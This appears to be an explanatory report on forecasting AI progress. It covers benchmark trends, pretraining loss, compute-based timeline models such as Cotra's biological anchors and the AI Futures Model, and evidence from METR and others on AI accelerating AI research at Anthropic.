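In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied the record. Epoch's September analysis found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Fable 5.2 is ahead of that pace, scoring 20 points more than Gemini 3 Pro, which came out a year earlier. But Gemini 3 Pro's estimated score had an error range of about seven points, so the difference between 14 and 20 could be partly noise.

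An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

The index depends on which benchmarks go into it. Todd's best guess is that progress in mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch's index, while Anthropic's internal version probably includes more coding and agentic work. Claude Mythos Preview gained about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version. Scores on the index also don't translate into human terms. Nobody knows what score an APS system would get, and Hong reports that the two models at the top of the index both fell short of the employee standard in Epoch's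 study of its own work.

### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful attempt to answer that question from benchmark data. It used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

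Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another used one line for reasoning models and a separate line for the rest, and a third allowed the line to bend. The other five get steeper over time at different rates, and the most extreme, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a definite date.

A flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still predict later ones badly, so Epoch tested the curves on data that hadn't been used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024 and checked how well each predicted the scores of the next six months. It then added one more model and repeated the test, continuing to the end of the data.

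On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, the two-line version predicted best. Reasoning models had jumped ahead of the others and were then improving about two to three times as fast. But several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, and by April 2026 the data weren't sufficient to distinguish between the two shapes. The difference matters a lot for forecasts, because a steeper line gives a shorter but constant doubling time, whereas on a steepening curve the doubling time keeps shrinking.

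Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which companies now train their models. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real acceleration.

The simplest explanation is that progress sped up most where companies were trying hardest. The three accelerating measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Companies also have a commercial reason to train for whatever customers and journalists look at. The same doubling times may therefore not apply to persuasion or military strategy, though the gains are real, since people use these models to write software.

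### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Some measurements are hard for a company to improve by practising the test. One is pretraining loss, a more basic measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, before developers teach it to reason or follow instructions.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how pretraining loss is calculated. The model takes the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it gives "chocolate" 50%, its loss on that word is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. At 90%, the loss would be 0.11. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these losses over a large amount of text, and lower is better.

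OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of how well its models predict on 22 November 2026. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most of what AI can do comes from this ability to predict, so companies should use it to set shared safety standards.

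Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to loss over time and found a sharp bend in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, or seven times as fast. At these rates, the model's typical probability for the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the bend and about 17% a year after it.

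The later rate rests on less than a year of data, and there is a fairly ordinary explanation for it. A comment in *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved those problems, it could apply two years of research and a backlog of unused computing power all at once. That would produce a steep fall for some months, followed by a return to a slower rate. The comment treats this as the default hypothesis, which seems reasonable until data from 2027 show whether the steep fall continues.

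The measurement might also be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the earlier line too flat, but it couldn't explain a fall in 2026. Toby Ord worries more broadly that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that this accounts for the bend.

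Even an accurate record of pretraining loss would not show most of the progress in capability between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 also had about the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on the ECI. At the ECI's recent rate of growth, that 22-point difference represents about a year and a half of progress, and much of it came from reinforcement learning.

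In 2026 the mismatch reversed, with loss falling abruptly while broader measures of capability stayed closer to their trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR published on 5 December to explain the mismatch. METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use long stretches of output, such as reasoning before an answer, and that loss doesn't measure this skill.

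Anthropic released its own curve on 4 December, which also shows loss falling over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss is also hard to use for predicting when an APS system will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk quoted by Mowshowitz, pointed out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Without such predictions, a forecaster can extend the curve to 2028 and still not know what a model at that point could do.

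## Models that forecast from computing power and research effort

Trend lines show how fast scores have risen, but they don't explain what would keep scores rising. Some forecasters therefore start from the inputs to AI development: chips, money, data and researchers' work. Their main quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If a company doubles its computing power and finds algorithms that need only a third as many operations for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold.

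A forecast of this kind needs an estimate of how much effective compute a system requires and another of how fast the supply is growing. If the requirement is R times what developers have today, and the supply grows g times a year, then:

years until the supply meets the requirement = log R ÷ log g

If R is 1,000, reaching the requirement takes 3 years with growth of 10 times a year and 5 years with growth of 4 times a year. A requirement 100 times larger adds only 2 years at the faster rate and 3.3 years at the slower one. So a forecaster can be badly wrong about the requirement and still get a useful date, as long as growth stays fast.

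### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 the best language model was GPT-3, which was too weak to show how much computation a far more capable system would need. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, looked to biology instead. She wanted to know how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and considered six possible answers:

- **Lifetime:** as much computation as a human brain does while a child grows up.
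- **Evolution:** as much as all animal nervous systems did over the whole of evolution.
- **Genome:** enough to train a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- **Neural network (three versions):** enough to train a brain-sized network by ordinary machine learning, with a short, medium or long wait for feedback.

Cotra gave most weight to the neural network anchors, for which she multiplied three quantities:

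training computation = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of its own experience. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. H is how long the model has to act before it gets useful feedback, and D is how many of these stretches it needs to learn from. If D is 3 × 10¹³, which roughly fits her results, the totals for two values of H are:

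feedback every second: 10¹⁶ × 1 × (3 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁹ operations

feedback once a year: 10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁷) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10³⁷ operations

A model that predicts text gets feedback on every word. One that learns to run research projects might have to wait months to find out whether a project worked. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Her medians for the neural network anchors ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, a ten-million-fold range. (Her H is not METR's time horizon, which measures the tasks a finished model can complete.)

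She combined the anchors into one distribution, reserving 10% of the probability for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She then projected chip prices, algorithmic progress and spending to estimate when someone could afford the training. Her median estimate was about 2050.

Two years later she moved it to 2040, and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her main reason was that she now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could then build AI to do the rest. She had previously been picturing AI that could do nearly all scientific work. AI research also seemed easier for AI to learn from quick feedback. She had also found that chips in 2020 gave nearly ten times more computation per dollar than she had assumed, an error equal to about eight years of falling prices at her projected rate. She has since given a 50% chance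 to a substantially weaker milestone by 2031 or 2032.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that the strange anchors contributed little to the forecast's error. The highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and dropping all but the most plausible one barely changes the result. The forecast was off because Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but according to Epoch AI's data it grew 10.7-fold. At a constant rate, the twelve orders of magnitude that Alexander says the model had to cross would take 22 years with 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years with 10.7-fold.

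Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She lowered this to about 1.3 because she expected slower progress on a task nobody had yet achieved. The actual figure for leading models was about 3. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, and the blogger nostalgebraist singled out that warning at the time.

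Holden Karnofsky had defended the method in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Using a model with such wide inputs to set bounds is sensible, but the bounds were also too narrow. Astral Codex Ten notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters' current medians.

### Davidson's model of partial automation

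Cotra's 2020 model left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research before it could do all of that research. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added this in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He kept the idea of a compute requirement but divided research and other work into many tasks, which AI takes over gradually as effective compute grows.

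As a simplified case, suppose a research project consists of ten equally long tasks, all of them necessary, and AI can do some of them instantly and for free. If AI does two, people finish the project 1.25 times as fast. If it does five, they finish twice as fast, and if it does nine, ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, when only a few tasks still need people. In Davidson's model, faster research raises effective compute sooner, which lets AI automate more tasks. This loop is weakened because each improvement is harder to find than the last and because experiments need computing power as well as researchers.

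According to Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* on Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. Alexander gives Davidson's median date for human-level AI as 2043, while the AI Futures Project gives it as 2040.

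In 2025 John Crox reran the model with Epoch AI's growth figures and got 2030. Alexander treats this as a success for the method, since 2030 matches what many forecasters now believe. But AGI has not arrived, so agreement between the forecasts doesn't show that they are accurate. Epoch AI's own model of this type, GATE, gives 2034 with its median settings.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) drops the brain and estimates the requirement from the performance of existing AI systems. It was the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues, who replaced the simpler model behind *AI 2027* with it. Its milestones have more exact definitions than the usual shorthand:

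| Milestone | What the system could do if someone dropped it into the present |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | With 5% of an AI company's computing power, replace all its human coders without slowing the work below what they could do unaided |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Also choose and interpret experiments as well as a staff whose members all matched the company's best researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | After three months' preparation, with a large technology company's resources, fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
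| Superintelligence | Do those jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above a median professional |

The original version uses METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. The forecaster chooses the horizon, at 80% success, that an AI would need to replace a company's coders. The model then estimates how horizons rise with effective compute and calculates how much the chosen horizon requires. It projects when effective compute will reach that amount, based on the company's chips, its human staff and the help they get from AI. The model repeats this thousands of times with different inputs to produce a range of dates.

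Nobody knows what horizon to choose as the threshold. Kokotajlo's median estimate was three years of human work, which he later lowered to one year, while Lifland's was 125 years. The best model of February 2026 had an 80% horizon of about an hour. Reaching one working year from there would take 11 doublings, and reaching 125 years would take 18. In April 2026, Kokotajlo assumed a doubling time of 4 months and Lifland assumed 4.5 months. If those rates held, the horizon would reach Kokotajlo's threshold in late 2029 and Lifland's in late 2032.

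Their forecasts were earlier than that, partly because they expected the trend to steepen. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite, which steady doubling never achieves. In December 2025, when Kokotajlo assumed steady doubling instead, his result moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent models, the result was 2030.

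After the Automated Coder arrives, the model depends mostly on what the authors call research taste: skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Coding agents can prepare experiments faster, but a company still has only so many chips to run them on. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. In simplified form:

research effort = research taste × number of experiments

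yearly growth in software efficiency = research effort ÷ Sᵝ

S is the efficiency already achieved, and β is how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If β were 1, a company that had doubled its efficiency would need twice the research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. Whether progress accelerates or slows down depends on whether AI's research taste improves fast enough to offset this growing difficulty. With Lifland's median settings and no gains from extra chips or better coding, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster.

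The authors say that only some of their inputs come from data. METR's doubling time and past growth in computing power are measured, though with uncertainty. The authors rely largely on judgement for the horizon an Automated Coder needs, how much the trend steepens and how fast research taste grows. They also call their modelling of the step from AI research to general ability very rough, so the TED-AI dates deserve less trust than the coding dates. None of the milestones is an APS system, which could arrive before TED-AI.

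### How the authors' medians have moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists past forecasts by the project's members. These are personal medians, which combine the model's output with whatever the forecaster thinks it leaves out. The coding milestone in the first row, the "superhuman coder", is somewhat more demanding.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo: coding | Kokotajlo: TED-AI | Lifland: coding | Lifland: TED-AI |
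|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Late 2029 | December 2030 | 2032 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | About mid 2029 | Mid 2030 | About mid 2033 |

The delay in 2025 came mostly from correcting the model. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old version to December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years came from expecting less help from AI before coding was fully automated. The old model had ignored the rising difficulty of research and contained a bug. Slower projected growth in chips and staff added about a year, and counting the computing power that experiments need added about another. Updated estimates of the time horizon trend accounted for the rest. The authors' own medians moved less than the model's, in Lifland's case because he had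 never fully trusted the old version.

New evidence played a larger part in the next revision. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's revised time horizons and strong results from new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the required horizon from three years to one. If the horizon doubles steadily every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, had meanwhile reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

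In August 2026 the medians moved only slightly earlier, but the AI Futures Project changed how it estimated them. As alternatives to time horizons, it added the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work because of AI. The project now gives uplift the most weight. An uplift of 1 means AI provides no help, so the project assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder.

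Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Other values that the authors discuss give quite different dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift required | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
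| 2 | 5 months | 32 (the full model's figure) | September 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff survey) | 3.5 months | 20 | May 2027 |
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |

The forecast depends much less on the required uplift than the older method's forecast did on the required horizon. It depends more on the present uplift, which people disagree about widely.

Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date, and this made him a little more confident. The agreement is some evidence, but the methods aren't fully independent. They all feed into the same projection of effective compute, and their inputs were chosen by the same few people, who acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views. Lifland had also seen some results before he set his uplift figures.

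Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time that August, thought the model's forecast was overconfident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, mainly to allow for factors missing from the model. The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

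### Titotal's criticism and the replies

The most detailed published attack on these methods concerns the old *AI 2027* model. In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through its code and objected most strongly to the steepening curve. In that version, the time horizon first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then:

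4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. Even an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of human work in 2025 would become a superhuman coder before 2030. Titotal also pointed out that little evidence supported the 10% figure, and that the simulations kept it fixed while varying less important inputs.

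Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, withdrew one of their arguments for the steepening curve and agreed that their choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary". But they defended including factors for which they had no data, because leaving out something important can distort a forecast as much as guessing it. They still thought superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were a serious possibility, with a probability above 10% even if the trend did not steepen. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model.

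Titotal was right about the curve, which is a good reason to ignore the old model's precise dates. A badly supported curve could be too slow as well as too fast, so the criticism doesn't show that the dates were too early. Other readers complained more broadly that a model with so many adjustable inputs mostly reproduces its authors' intuitions. Lifland said he had tried to avoid this but had probably done it to some extent. The model is still useful for showing which intuitions matter, and readers who disagree can enter their own on its website.

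The newer model has drawn a similar objection. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a finite machine can't have an infinite time horizon. A software engineer does perhaps ten years of actual engineering in a career, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman, and steady doubling can reach ten years. Chess programs passed the best humans long ago without becoming infinitely good. Kokotajlo replies that he understands a horizon as the task length beyond which it would be better to hire a person. Once no such length exists, the horizon is infinite even though the machine is finite. Each position is consistent with its own definition of a horizon, and this difference in definitions helps explain why the project now prefers to extrapolate uplift.

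### Chips, electricity, data and money

All these models assume that companies can keep increasing the inputs. Alexander uses figures from Epoch AI in which computing power for the largest training runs grows by a factor of 3.6 each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would take 6.3 years to grow a thousandfold instead of 2.9. The real delay would probably be longer, since researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

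Some of the recent growth cannot last, because companies achieved it by training for longer and moving more of their computing power into reinforcement learning. A training run can't double in length every year, and reinforcement learning's share of computing power can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic indicated in early 2025 that they could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning at the same rate. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that growth in computing power would begin slowing in about four years, around 2029.

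The most direct test of whether a system is "financially feasible" is whether companies could pay to train it. Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every two and a half years. If so, and the computing power used for training grows 3.6-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $150 billion in five years. Companies could pay for that if their revenue grew as fast. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would grow more than a thousandfold in five years, easily covering the cost. If revenue only doubled each year, it would grow 32-fold, and training would take up nearly five times its original share of revenue.

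Revenue growth will have to slow eventually. If revenue kept growing 4.1-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion by the end of 2031, close to the output of the world economy. The forecasters call this extrapolation a bit silly but give it some weight, because AI that could do nearly all work might earn an unusually large share of world income. In August they used growth of 5 to 7 times a year for the leading company, below the tenfold annual growth Anthropic had achieved for several years.

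Chips and electricity take longer to arrange than money. One commenter on the forum version of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* thought that training systems drawing 20 to 50 gigawatts were becoming more likely for 2030 to 2035. That is the output of 20 to 50 large nuclear reactors, or roughly 4% to 10% of average electricity use in the United States. The estimate depends on an AI company earning about $1 trillion a year, and on the money reaching chip factories and power suppliers years in advance, because a company that became rich in 2033 could not buy 50 gigawatts of data centres that same year. However, Halstead said in August 2026 that the model's projections of computing power were out of date and that he now expected more investment.

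Data is harder to quantify. Most public text is already in use, so further growth depends on recordings, practice tasks and text that AI generates. The AI Futures Model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland suspects this is slightly optimistic, especially if generated data proves a poor substitute, so he moves his forecast later.

These limits matter much more for forecasts of 2030 than of 2070. In her 2022 revision, Cotra gave transformative AI almost a 4% chance of arriving in each year from 2036 to 2040, but only 1% a year over the next decade, because she expected the spending boom to be over by then. But a system that is too expensive to train one year may soon become affordable. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year and chip prices kept falling at Cotra's rate, a system that cost $100 billion to train in 2030 would cost about $100 million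 in 2035.

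## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

A forecast that extends past trends assumes that whatever drove them will continue much as before. That assumption fails if AI takes over a growing share of AI research. Better AI would lead to better research and so to still better AI, and a system that seemed ten years away might be only two or three. Scientists have speculated about self-improving machines for decades. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) observed in *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report, that AI systems were becoming integral to research at the leading companies.

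### When the feedback loop sustains itself

AI can speed up AI research without starting a runaway process, because each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. Suppose AI software doubles in efficiency in 12 months, and the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work. If the better AI makes research 1.8 times as fast, the next doubling takes:

12 × 1.5 ÷ 1.8 = 10 months

The one after that takes 8.3 months, and the doublings keep getting faster. But if the better AI makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the next doubling takes:

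12 × 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 15 months

The doubling after that takes almost 19 months. AI still helps in this second case, since the next doubling would have taken 18 months without it, but progress slows down.

Acceleration therefore sustains itself only if each doubling speeds up research more than it makes the next one harder. In the example, chips and human staff stay fixed, and growth in either would shorten all these times. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed economic models of this condition for self-sustaining acceleration in a July 2026 note for METR.

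David Thorstad, the philosopher who put Carlsmith's overall risk at 0.00002%, doubts that such a loop could keep accelerating for long, partly because researchers make the easy discoveries first. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that it takes 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip as it did in the early 1970s.

That example can also support the case for a self-sustaining loop. Over those four decades, transistor density doubled about 20 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of density. If denser chips had increased research effort in proportion, the loop would easily have sustained itself. Returns were much worse in the American economy as a whole, where research effort has risen more than twentyfold since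 the 1930s but productivity growth has slowed.

So AI progress could accelerate even if ideas get harder to find, depending on how quickly they get harder, and nobody has measured that well. Thorstad's argument is stronger for a long series of doublings, because good returns on the first few are weak evidence about returns on the twentieth.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from inside one company, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal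 data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

METR took no payment but accepted free tokens from Anthropic. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could turn down requests for data and redact anything that wasn't public.

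Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this on measurements using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
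| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress in one year. The 95% interval is too narrow because it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. METR found that most alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so 1.1 to 2.9 is a better range to draw from the benchmarks.

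METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep and mean that 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 may be too low.

The result also depends on unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. That reading is less plausible once the unreleased models are included, because they continue the steeper trend.

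### What caused the speed-up?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

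Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

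METR had little obvious reason to exaggerate. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and does not accept compensation for its evaluations. Its judgement deserves some weight for that reason, and because it saw much more than anyone else outside the company. But other researchers can't reanalyse the hidden evidence the way they reanalysed METR's time horizons.

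In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*: perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credits coding agents with that change, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores began a similar faster rise about a year later.

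This explanation fits the late-2025 bend well, and METR agrees that AI was not the only cause then. It also fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, since each company would have had its one speed-up at a different time. It explains less well why METR, after seeing the hidden evidence, attributed most of the *current* acceleration to AI. A one-time gain from reinforcement learning should leave Anthropic's scores rising along a steeper but fairly straight line, as nostalgebraist thinks they have so far, whereas a strong feedback loop should make the line keep bending upwards.

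### How much faster do researchers work?

If AI is speeding up progress, it should also be making researchers much more productive. This labour uplift is hard to measure, and people are poor judges of how much more productive AI makes them.

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which experienced open-source developers took 20% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. It started a larger trial with newer tools that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR doesn't trust the results. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do some tasks without AI. The people most likely to refuse are probably those whom AI helps most, so leaving them out makes AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time people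 who ran several AI agents at once.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise still implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

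Staff estimates are higher. Brinsa reports that in informal polls on Slack, a messaging service, in October, Anthropic's employees put their personal speed-up from the company's best unreleased model at about 12-fold on average. METR gave the polls very little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had used that survey as part of its case that its models were *not* close to automating research, so a bad survey can lead to underestimates of AI's effect as well as overestimates.

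Even if the 12-fold figure was reported honestly, it may be a poor measure of the pace of AI progress. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may spend the time saved waiting for a training run. She may also be doing tasks she wouldn't have bothered with before, which makes AI look more useful than it is. Twenty extra charts, for example, are not twenty times as valuable as the one she would have made by hand.

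### Cotra's calculation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) started with METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled and worked backwards to labour uplift, asking how much faster researchers must be working to produce that doubling. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

She first separated computing power from algorithms. Both contribute to effective compute, and only algorithms had sped up. With the Epoch AI growth rates that Alexander used, training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, so effective compute grows 10.8-fold. Two years of that progress in a single year would be:

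10.8² ≈ 117-fold

Computing power still contributes only a factor of 3.6 to the 117-fold gain, so algorithms have to contribute a factor of 117 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 32 instead of 3. On a logarithmic scale, that makes algorithmic progress about 3.2 times as fast. Cotra estimated 2.5 to 3 times, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it were uncertain.

The next step goes from algorithms to labour. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so doubling their working speed doesn't double their discoveries. Cotra assumed that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally:

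pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments is no higher than it would otherwise have been, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so doubling the speed of AI research takes 4 times as much labour and tripling it takes 9 times as much.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic had already been moving at the higher pace for months, so keeping it up would take more labour than starting it did. Cotra estimated that the uplift needed by now was perhaps tenfold, but stressed that it could be substantially more or less. A tenfold uplift is like giving each researcher ten working days for every day that passes. That is much more than having ten times the staff, because large teams are hard to coordinate.

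The result depends heavily on the inputs. The table repeats the calculation with the same growth rates but without Cotra's last adjustment for harder ideas.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 3 times |

The result depends just as much on weighting labour and computing power equally. In the middle row, the uplift needed would be about 4 times if labour had a weight of 70%, and about 22 times if it had a weight of 30%. The calculation also assumes that a point on Anthropic's index always represents the same growth in effective compute. If reinforcement learning raised benchmark scores with fewer resources than earlier methods did, the index could rise faster without so large a change in labour.

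Cotra noticed that her figure of 10 was close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. That is mildly reassuring, but both figures are so uncertain that the match could easily be chance. Her more general point is more reliable. If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive, because much of that progress comes from computing power, which AI hasn't increased.

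She also warned that the acceleration could compound. She wrote that if it fed back fully into research, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

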